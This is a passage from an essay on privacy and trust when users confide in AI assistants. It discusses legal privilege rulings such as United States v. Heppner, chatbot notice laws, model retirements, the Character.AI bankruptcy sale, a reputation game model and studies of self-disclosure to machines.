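Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can hardly be loyal to its users when its directors answer to shareholders and it profits from those users' data. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's free accounts, which carry advertisements, than to Claude, which has none. Lior notes that lawmakers have not widely adopted the information fiduciary idea.

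Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which does not depend on loyalty, holds that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was first given (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). Later versions describe each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). If the nurse tells her doctor about the sedatives in confidence, the flow fits medical norms. If the doctor's office then tells an advertiser, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the office has violated her privacy even if she signed a form.

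Contextual integrity could help a provider decide what to leave out of a privacy notice. Nissenbaum pointed out in 2011 that people don't read complete notices, and that notices short enough to read omit important details. If users already know the ordinary rules, the provider only needs to state where it departs from them. Few people who describe a symptom expect a contractor to read it, so Google's notice would mention human review near the top. It wouldn't need to explain that Google stores the chat users can see on their screen.

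It is less clear which ordinary rules apply to a general-purpose assistant. The nurse may use it as a search engine, a pharmacist and a counsellor on the same day, and each role has different norms. Norms also change over time. If people got used to advertisements based on their chats, such advertising would no longer count as a departure from the norm, and a provider could leave it out of the notice just when it had become most common.

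### *United States v. Heppner*

American courts have so far applied older rules. The federal court in Manhattan was the first to decide whether chats with a public AI system about a criminal investigation were privileged, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that they were not.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He typed in some information from his lawyers and later gave them the results, but they had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

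Heppner's lawyers first claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of those elements missing. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim. He added, quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. He found the question of purpose harder to decide, but Heppner had acted on his own, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

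Rakoff also held that the chats were not confidential, citing the February 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy. In it, Anthropic told users that it collected their messages and Claude's replies, used them for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including regulators. It could also disclose data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He also held that Heppner had waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

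For support, Rakoff cited a January ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The court saw little privacy interest in chats that users had volunteered and the company kept in the normal course of business. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs.

Heppner also claimed protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. That claim failed because his lawyers had not directed the work and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

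Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer. They argue that confidentiality should not depend on terms that "few users read and no user negotiates". Cloud storage companies have similar terms, yet lawyers who take reasonable precautions can use their services without losing privilege. A client who relies on an AI translator to talk to her lawyer may lose the privilege she would keep if she could pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour. Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* summarises a Harvard Law Review commentary that makes a similar comparison with Gmail.

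Rakoff's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants franker notices. If a provider's warning shows that a user had no reason to expect confidentiality, a clearer warning gives her opponents a stronger argument. The nurse could lose a legal protection because OpenAI gave her an honest warning, even if she never read it. Lawmakers could prevent this by providing that notifying users does not waive their rights.

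The FBI also got the documents from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. A notice that described only the provider's servers would not have covered the risk that police find a copy the user has saved or printed.

### Rulings since *Heppner*

Other courts have been more protective of AI chats, mostly under the work-product doctrine. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings in about four months, all from trial courts and none yet reviewed on appeal.

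On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a Michigan magistrate judge ruled that work product protection covered the ChatGPT materials of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a civil suit. People lose that protection when they disclose material to an opponent or make it likely to reach one. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, the court reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so Warner had done neither by using ChatGPT.

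Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell took a similar approach in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment case in Colorado. Archie Morgan was also representing himself, so there was no gap between client and lawyer as there had been in *Heppner*. The judge compared assistants to email services, whose users keep some privacy even though a company stores their messages. The judge thought the case for privacy might be stronger for assistants because they "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to reveal more. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with confidential material from the case, and could no longer put such material into ordinary consumer assistants.

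*Morgan* weakens the claim that perceptions have nothing to do with duties. An assistant's manner led people to expect privacy, and the court treated that expectation as reasonable. Dominguez Braswell looked at users' conversations with the assistant, whereas Rakoff looked at a document they rarely read. If other courts follow *Morgan*, a provider that trains its assistant to sound like a confidant may find it harder to argue that nobody expected confidentiality.

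Two rulings in June went further in practice. In Texas, Judge Dorfman read a party representative's ChatGPT conversations privately, protected most of them, and expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) and Baker Donelson. In New York, Judge Rhonda Fischer followed *Morgan* in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and replies. *Assini* is the closest of these cases to the nurse's worry, because the other side sought the chats directly from the company that held them.

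Some rulings go the other way. Charlotin's database of decisions, *AI Privilege*, lists a Connecticut case in which a court ordered disclosure of any AI prompts an expert witness had used. It also quotes a British tribunal's remark that putting client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. That description is inaccurate, since a private chat is not a public web page, but it still gives lawyers a reason to avoid doing this. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that a judge found a man had violated a protective order by giving an AI program access to a folder of confidential files on his computer, though he argued that he had uploaded nothing. By that reasoning, users can share a secret with an assistant without typing it.

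The protective rulings would not help the nurse much, because they cover people preparing for litigation and she is asking about a patient or a habit before any case exists. If she later faced a lawsuit, her opponent could argue that the chat was an ordinary record. Courts have also left several questions open. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists whether a different provider's privacy policy would change the result, and Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) notes that nobody had tested business accounts with negotiated confidentiality terms. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) suggests that the privilege might cover a client's use of AI if a lawyer directs it, as it can with an accountant the lawyer has hired. A notice could not reliably promise her protection on any of these grounds.

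Such disputes already involve real chats. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Your AI chats could be used in court* that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that in December 2026 a California judge ordered Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations made public in lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had fought to keep them secret.

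### Proposals for an AI privilege

Altman has argued since 2025 for a new privilege that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a doctor or lawyer. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a September 2025 post, he said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this protection. He also said the company might have people review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that an attorney-client relationship with software could exist under present law, and Robbins opposes any AI privilege.

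People ask assistants questions they would once have taken to professionals, and some cannot afford a professional. That is a good reason to protect at least some chats. But a privilege covering all chats would also hide ordinary evidence of fraud or violence, and one limited to "therapeutic" or "legal" chats would leave users guessing which chats were protected. The nurse's question about a double dose, for example, is partly medical, partly legal and partly a plea for reassurance.

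OpenAI also has an interest in whether chats are privileged, because in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits they are evidence about the company's own conduct. A law could give the privilege to users alone, as it belongs to patients in therapy, so that OpenAI could not invoke it for its own benefit.

Users would still need most of the notice even if the law created a broad privilege. The privilege would stop a court from demanding the nurse's words, but OpenAI could still train on them, show them to a reviewer or choose to report her. Preventing that would require a duty of confidentiality. Lawmakers who followed Altman's comparison with doctors would create one only if they copied the doctor's duties as well as the patient's privilege.

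### What notice laws require

Legislators have mostly required chatbots to identify themselves as machines. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Utah passed a narrower law on mental health chatbots in 2025. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data.

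| Law | What the user must learn | What it covers about a confession |
|---|---|---|
| New York | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | Nothing about who may read it |
| California | That the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors also get reminders | Nothing about who may read it |
| Utah | That the chatbot is AI, before they use it | Limits on selling or sharing what users type |
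| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Nothing about who may read it |
| GDPR, Article 13 | Who holds their data, why, for how long, and who may receive it | Storage and release, in general terms |

New York and California also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California makes them publish theirs. The published procedures give users some idea of how the chatbot will respond to one kind of confession, but not of who may receive it afterwards. Both laws concern companion products, and a provider could argue that a general assistant isn't one.

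Utah's law comes closest to a duty of confidentiality. It restricts the sharing of what users type, with exceptions that include one for contractors who help run the chatbot. But it applies only to chatbots that offer, or would seem to a reasonable person to offer, mental health treatment, so it probably would not cover a nurse who asked ChatGPT about a painkiller.

The GDPR does require a company to tell users, when it collects their data, what will happen to a confession. However, the company can meet this requirement with a privacy policy that lists "categories of recipients", such as public authorities, without explaining what would lead it to contact them. It also doesn't have to repeat the information when a user moves from discussing a rota to confessing a theft.

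## Whether an assistant lasts long enough to have a reputation

None of these laws requires a provider to tell the nurse that it has replaced the model she confided in last spring. If she can trust an assistant much as she trusts a person, this is a serious omission. People can trust each other fairly safely partly because they remember how others have behaved. A ward manager who gossips becomes known for it, and the nurses stop telling her things. The ABI model represents this as a feedback loop, in which the outcome of one risk changes how the trustor sees the trustee before taking the next. The loop requires the same trustee to be there next time and the trustor to be able to see the outcome, and often neither is true with an assistant.

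### What a user can learn from earlier chats

Users do learn something from experience. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others did (3.43 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Trust may also have led them to use it more, as the researchers acknowledge. One interviewee had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it with complex questions after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He could correct his trust because anyone can look up a reference, but the misuse of a confession happens on a company's servers, where users can't see it.

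The nurse would learn little by first testing ChatGPT with a small confession, such as a missed shift, as a careful employee might test a manager. With memory off, ChatGPT cannot bring up the shift in the next chat, whatever OpenAI has done with the information. With memory on, it may not bring up the shift because the shift wasn't relevant. Either way, she would not find out whether a reviewer read the message.

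Justified trust grows slowly when misuse is hard to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse thinks the provider is equally likely to keep her confidences or to misuse them every month, and that she would have a 5% chance each month of discovering any misuse. After ten months without discovering any, she should put the chance that the provider is keeping her confidences at about 63%. She would need almost five years without discovering any to reach 95%. If she were certain to notice misuse, one such month would be enough.

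Unlike people, assistants also talk to many users at once through copies of the same model. This could help reputations form, because what one user discovers about a model is good evidence about the copies everyone else uses, while one patient's experience of a doctor is much weaker evidence about other doctors. But the chats are private, so users have to publish their experiences before anyone can compare them. The copy that answers the nurse today also has no record of what another copy promised her yesterday unless the memory feature supplies it.

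An assistant has little to lose by repeating a secret. A manager who does so may lose friends, standing and perhaps her job, but ChatGPT has no salary or career. OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a model that behaves badly, which may protect later users, but it is unclear whether that prospect deters a model during a conversation. An assistant may still be discreet because its developer trained it to be. A user is then relying on its integrity, and the best evidence of that is the particular model's past conduct.

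### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and rather flattering manner, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The share was presumably higher among paying users, the only ones who could choose it.

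The replacements did not last long either. GPT-5.1, released the previous November, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations have even less say, because OpenAI automatically moves their workspaces to its newest models and offers older ones only for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

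Many users reacted to losing GPT-4o as if they had lost someone. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of personal attachment in 402 (27%). "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Others called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Some tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before it went, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of posts from just after the August switch, 78.4% of posts in Japanese expressed attachment, compared with 38.2% of those in English. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so these percentages do not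 describe ChatGPT users in general.

The protests support one part of the first view, because these users treated GPT-4o as a particular party and noticed when GPT-5 replaced it, although the name on the screen was still ChatGPT. But they could therefore infer little about GPT-5 from what they had learned about GPT-4o's tact over many months. Their old chats stayed in their accounts, so if the nurse had told GPT-4o about the sedatives and left memory on, GPT-5 could have drawn on a confession she never made to it. A new ward manager does not normally learn everything that staff told her predecessor in private.

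But the switch did not change who owned the servers, and anyone who could read the nurse's chat on 12 February could still read it on 14 February.

### When it pays a company to keep secrets

A defender of the company view can therefore say that OpenAI outlasts its models and has a reputation to protect. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps argued more generally that a firm's reputation can outlast the people in it, because whoever runs the firm next also profits from its good name. How far this protects a confession depends on what the firm could gain by breaking the confidence and how likely it is to be caught. A simple repeated game makes this relationship exact.

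Suppose a user confides in an assistant every month. The provider earns v from her, perhaps through a subscription, in a month when it honours her confidences. If it exploits them, by using what she said in a way that would make her leave if she knew, it earns an extra g. She finds out with probability p and then leaves for good. The provider values next month's income at d times this month's, where d is between 0 and 1.

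A provider that always honours her confidences earns a total of

V = v + dv + d²v + … = v/(1 − d)

If it exploits her this month and behaves well afterwards, it earns v + g now. It keeps her future custom, which is worth dV today, only if she does not find out. Its expected total is

v + g + (1 − p)dV

Honouring her confidences is at least as profitable when V is no smaller than this total. Since V equals v + dV, the condition simplifies to

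g ≤ v·p·d/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the future income the provider expects to lose by exploiting her. A provider that planned to exploit her every month until she noticed would face the same limit.

With v = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 9 if she is certain to find out, so the provider would refuse to sell her secret for eight months' income from her. If she has only a 5% chance of finding out, the limit falls to 0.45, and the provider would sell it for half a month's income. The table shows the limit for other values, with v = 1.

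| Chance that she finds out | d = 0.99 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A provider that expects to be in business for decades has a higher d than one that may not last the year.

The condition can also apply to the assistant itself. The assistant earns nothing when the user returns, so its v is 0, the limit is 0, and reputation does not restrain it at all. But it has no obvious use for the money from selling a secret, so its g may be 0 as well. The game shows only that the assistant lacks one reason for discretion that a company has, not that it has a motive to betray anyone.

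These numbers depend on several assumptions. The provider cares only about money, the same sums are at stake every month, and nobody knows which month will be the last. The user never suspects an honest provider. If she catches a dishonest one, she stops using it entirely, but no other users leave with her. No court or regulator fines the provider.

### Whether users would find out and leave

The assumption that she leaves alone makes the brand argument look weaker than it is. If a provider sells the chats of 100 users, each with an independent 5% chance of finding out, the chance that at least one finds out is over 99%. If that user tells a newspaper and all 100 leave, the limit on the gain per user rises from 0.45 to about 8.9. Reputation should therefore be a fairly good defence against practices that affect everybody, such as selling chats to advertisers.

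The calculation works less well for the nurse. If OpenAI passed only her chat to her licensing board, other users would have nothing to discover, and some who heard about it might approve. The calculation also assumes that users find out independently. If the only evidence is on the provider's servers, 100 users are hardly more likely to see it than one, and an employee, an auditor or a lawsuit would have to expose it.

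Fines would help, but they also depend on detection. If a regulator fined the provider F each time a user discovered a breach, the expected cost of exploiting her would rise by p·F. At a 5% chance of detection, a fine worth 100 months of her business would raise the limit from 0.45 to 5.45. Supporters of confidentiality rules therefore have as much reason to want breaches detected as defenders of the brand do.

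It is also doubtful that users leave once they find out. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 132 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University clearly saw a chatbot's failures. In each of seven rounds, a student received 100 virtual coins, decided how many to invest on the advice of the chatbot, Tobi, saw the result, and rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10. The researchers had arranged for the investments to lose money in rounds 4 and 6.

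| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (loss) | 5 | 6 (loss) | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust after the result | 7.40 | 7.81 | 8.23 | 6.18 | 7.34 | 5.53 | 7.06 |

Trust rose while Tobi did well, fell by about two points after each loss and partly recovered after the next gain, much as the feedback loop predicts. Investments changed much less. The average fell from 76 coins to 71 after the first loss and reached its highest level, 79, in the last round, perhaps because the students had no reason to hold anything back.

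If a provider that is caught loses only 7% of a user's business, roughly the size of that first fall, the limit when detection is certain drops from 9 to about 0.6. This figure is only illustrative, because the students were investing virtual coins and may have blamed their losses on bad luck or poor skill. They might react far more strongly to a betrayed secret. Trained operators typed Tobi's replies, so the study shows how people treat something they believe to be a chatbot.

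Tobi spoke to half the students like a friend and to the other half like a servant, calling them "master". The students with the friendly version invested more at the start (76 coins against 66), and their trust ratings fell less after the first loss (by 1.5 points against 2.6). McAllister expected the same leniency between close colleagues. If it also extends to secrets, the assistants that people confide in most would lose the least trust after a breach. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut their investments after the loss.

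The brand argument also assumes that users consider reputation when deciding whom to trust. The Edinburgh survey offers only weak support for this. Students who thought ChatGPT had a better reputation trusted it somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.23. But once the researchers controlled for six other perceptions, including expertise and risk, reputation no longer predicted trust (a coefficient of −0.01). Reputation may still matter indirectly, if it makes ChatGPT seem more expert. A sample of 115 students, two-thirds of them in computer science, could also easily miss a small effect. And the survey asked about trust in general, while a student who trusts ChatGPT to summarise an article may not trust OpenAI with a secret. Still, the results suggest that these students relied more on their own impressions than on what others thought, and those impressions are least useful for judging how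 a company handles chats.

### Character.AI changes hands

The game also assumes that nobody knows which month will be the last, but a company running out of money often knows. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Some of its characters play therapists or doctors, and users have told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

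In a test by two consumer groups, a therapist character on Character.AI invited confidences by saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company told users in its documents that it did not sell personal information for money (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*), but the documents also allowed it to transfer that information if somebody bought the business. Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office wanted to know whether earlier versions had mentioned such transfers and how the company had told users about the changes.

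The opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was a company formed on 13 November. Character.AI selected it the next day, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, with their chats, internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

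The contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's several promises in the contract about user consent and age checks lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards. The buyer also would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department.

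The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. Smirks and Pangs nevertheless won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the chats move with the app so that users can keep reading them, and that the accounts of under-18s will not be transferred. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it at the end of the month.

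If the judge approves, an adult who confided in a character last summer will be trusting a different company by January. She may not notice, because the name, the characters and the models will stay the same. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, saw the model change while the company stayed the same. A user who relies on the brand's reputation would be judging the new company by the conduct of people who have left.

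Kreps's argument still partly applies after a sale. A buyer that pays over $32 million to run an app has a reason to keep its users, and abusing their chats could drive them away. But Smirks and Pangs has no record to examine, and its bid also covered the models and the brand, so the price does not show how much it values users' goodwill.

By October, future business was worth almost nothing to the old company, so its concern for its reputation could offer almost no protection. The law restrained the sale instead. Character.AI agreed to leave out minors' accounts after the states objected, and a privacy ombudsman now advises the court. An analyst quoted by Smalley expected the old privacy policy to bind a buyer until users consented to a new one, but the states saw nothing in the November contract that would hold this buyer to it. Users can't be expected to resolve that disagreement before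 they type.

Deleting chats before the sale might not remove every trace of them. The sale includes Character.AI's models, which are trained on users' conversations, and Jones points out that models can sometimes retain personal information from their training data.

### What the notice would have to add

The draft notice for the nurse described ChatGPT and OpenAI as they were on one evening. To cover what may happen later, it would need a passage like this:

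> You are talking to a model that we introduced in September and may retire with two weeks' notice. If memory is on, the model that replaces it may use what you write here. If we sell this service or go bankrupt, the buyer may receive your chats, and our current promises may not bind it. We will tell you before any sale so that you can delete your chats. We will also tell you whenever a person reads this chat or we give it to anyone outside the company, unless the law forbids it.

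The last two sentences commit the provider to future action. Telling users when someone has read or released a chat would do the most for reputation, because it would raise the chance of detection. At d = 0.9, raising that chance from 5% to 50% increases the limit from 0.45 to 4.5. Such a promise would also let the feedback loop work for secrets, since a month without a notice would give the nurse some evidence that nobody had read or released the chats.

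The warning about a sale would be most useful if it gave users time to act. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* recommends that providers publish retirement schedules and run old and new models side by side for a while to soften users' reaction. A similar period before a sale would let users decide which chats they wanted the buyer to have.

Researchers could find out whose reputation users rely on by studying cases where only the company or only the assistant changes. The Character.AI sale offers an unusual opportunity, because the characters stay while the owner changes. With the consent of adult users, researchers could tell a random half of them about the new owner and compare what the two halves confide afterwards. They could run the same test when a provider replaces only the model. If news of a new owner reduces confessions and news of a new model does not, users are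 relying on the company's reputation. The opposite result would suggest that they rely on the assistant's. If neither makes any difference, reputation is probably not why people confess, and a notice should mainly describe safeguards.

Whether reputation restrains a provider is a separate question that depends mainly on how often users discover misuse. An auditor with access to a provider's records could estimate this by checking how many of the users whose chats staff had read or released knew about it. With d at 0.9, users would have to discover at least 11% of breaches for reputation to outweigh a gain equal to one month's income from the user.

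## Whether people confess because they trust

People may confess to an assistant without trusting anyone very much. The ABI model's rule is that trust must exceed perceived risk (T > R), and a low perceived risk can satisfy it even when trust is not high.

The model does not separate at least two parts of the risk of telling a secret: the listener's judgement (J) and the consequences if the secret travels further (C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nurse's trust in her ward manager is 6, while J is 4 and C is 5. The total risk of 9 exceeds her trust, so she says nothing about the sedatives. Her trust in an assistant is only 4, but she thinks a machine cannot look down on her (J = 0) and assumes that hardly anyone will read the chat (C = 3). The risk now seems lower than her trust, so she tells the assistant, although she trusts it less than she trusts the manager. If C is really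 5, a notice about the assistant's skill and good intentions would not correct her mistake.

J fits better under risk than under trust because most users would expect any machine to lack an opinion of them, so their belief has little to do with this particular assistant. Mayer and colleagues might object, since they count beliefs about how a particular listener will behave as part of trust. Their objection would hold for a manager known to sneer at people, because that belief is about the particular manager.

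### The same interviewer with and without a listener

In the classic experiment, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people hold back because they believe a person is listening. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist, a classified advertising site, for a spoken interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who nodded, smiled and asked questions such as how easily they slept. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it like a puppet and could see and hear them. Independently of what participants were told, a hidden operator chose SimSensei's replies in some interviews and software chose them in the rest.

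| Average score after the interview | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged badly | 16.54 | 18.61 |
| Impression management (trying to look good) | 56.29 | 59.76 |

What participants believed about the operator affected both scores, but the real operator had no detectable effect on either. The paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 of a standard deviation, but the effect calculated from its averages and test statistic is a modest 0.4 or so. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants, 21 because the operator had learned what the participant had been told, and most of the others because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Excluding people who did not believe the story makes the two groups less comparable than random assignment would suggest.

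The scores measure only how participants felt. A journal article by the same team, with Lucas as first author, also examined disclosure. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants disclosed more openly when they thought only a computer was listening. One person who had heard about the colleague next door complained to Gratch's team, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

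The interviewer had the same face, voice and stock of questions in both groups, so a warmer manner cannot explain the difference. Trust might still explain it, because people may trust software more than a stranger in the next room. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on trust or privacy.

They also describe an older survey method in which respondents write down a sensitive answer and seal it in an envelope. Respondents know that somebody will eventually read it, but they answer more honestly than they do aloud. They seem to hold back when someone is forming an opinion of them at that moment. A 1996 review quoted by Gratch and colleagues found that people also disclosed more to computerised questionnaires, and suggested that computers give "an illusion of privacy". The nurse typing after a night shift has nobody in front of her, even if one of Google's reviewers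 reads the chat next month.

*Disclosure is not destigmatization* describes a later study in which American service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. The comparison mixes J with C, because the standard assessment is official and service members may have feared both an interviewer's opinion and damage to their careers.

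Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 participants chat online with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, those who disclosed to the supposed chatbot gained as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed to the supposed person, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. The participants disclosed because the experiment required it, so the result cannot explain why anyone would choose to. But it does make it more plausible that people confess to chatbots because the risk is low, since if both listeners help equally, a small difference in embarrassment could determine which one people choose.

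These experiments predate today's assistants, which can discuss almost anything a user brings up and have hundreds of millions of weekly users. SimSensei used a fixed library of questions and responses, and its participants had little experience of talking to machines.

### Choosing an AI over a stranger

The best recent evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In three studies, 1,951 participants were asked to recall an important emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. Participants also rated both listeners on four qualities.

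| | AI's advantage, among those who chose AI | AI's advantage, among those who chose a person | Link with the choice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | −0.10 | −2.24 | 3.25 |
| Not judging | +1.93 | about 0 | 2.25 |
| Good advice | +0.63 | −1.26 | 1.40 |
| Confidentiality | +1.04 | −0.97 | 1.36 |

The first two columns give differences in average ratings. The odds ratio shows how strongly each belief predicted the choice with the other three held constant. A ratio of 1 means no link.

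Support is close to benevolence and advice to ability, so the strong link between support and the choice of confidant is good evidence for trust. But the people who chose AI did not think it more supportive than a stranger. They thought its greatest advantage was that it would not judge them, so people seem to choose a machine to avoid judgment, even though they go to other people for support. Confidentiality had the weakest link with the choice, though most of a notice would correct users' beliefs about it.

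Shi and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so people may have adjusted their ratings to suit a preference they already had. They partly guarded against this by putting the ratings before the choice in some studies and after it in others.

In the second and third studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with a person or an AI for five minutes, regardless of which they had chosen. Those who talked to a person found that person much less judgemental than they had expected (by 1.23 points). Those who talked to the AI thought it more supportive than they had before (by 1.07 points), and 70% of them would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

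Trust can therefore follow a confession. A user may first confide because no one is there to judge her, find the reply kind, and come back because she now thinks well of the assistant. This is the feedback loop in the ABI model, started by a low R. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI only when the conversations became personal.

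However, some people feel judged by chatbots too and hold back for that reason, according to *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025). That paper mentions an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to either a person or an "AI assistant". If a human-sounding label makes people feel judged, they should disclose less to friendlier assistants. But personalisation made Conversea seem more human and, by Lalot's account, made people more willing to share. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* notes other research in which distrust of algorithms may outweigh the relief of having no human listener, particularly when the stakes are high, as in healthcare.

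A simple risk account also has trouble explaining the effect of memory. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment that followed users over time, people shared more opinions and personal experiences with a model that had memory than with one that did not. Yet an assistant that remembers is riskier to confide in, because someone else could find what it has stored, as the nurse's husband could on her laptop. Users may have seen only the benefit of not having to repeat themselves, or being remembered may have made them feel cared for, which would support an explanation based on trust.

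### What chat logs contain

Chat logs come closer to the confessions a notice has to cover, because the users had their own reasons for typing. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models. Its users got free access in return for agreeing to let researchers collect and share their chats. In a sample of 5,000 English conversations, software found identifying details in over 70%, though many were names of fictional characters. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that such software does not look for, like drug use or sexual preferences.

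WildChat's users had agreed to have their chats shared, so confidence in privacy probably does not explain what they typed. Some may have felt safe because they did not need an account. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that people came to WildChat to hide erotic or forbidden requests from OpenAI, which would make the collection more sensitive than ordinary chats.

Newer studies use complete ChatGPT histories that people have donated. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, and found personal data in 35% of the conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their categories show that most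 of this information was not confession.

| Subject | Share of messages with personal information | Roughly one message in |
|---|---|---|
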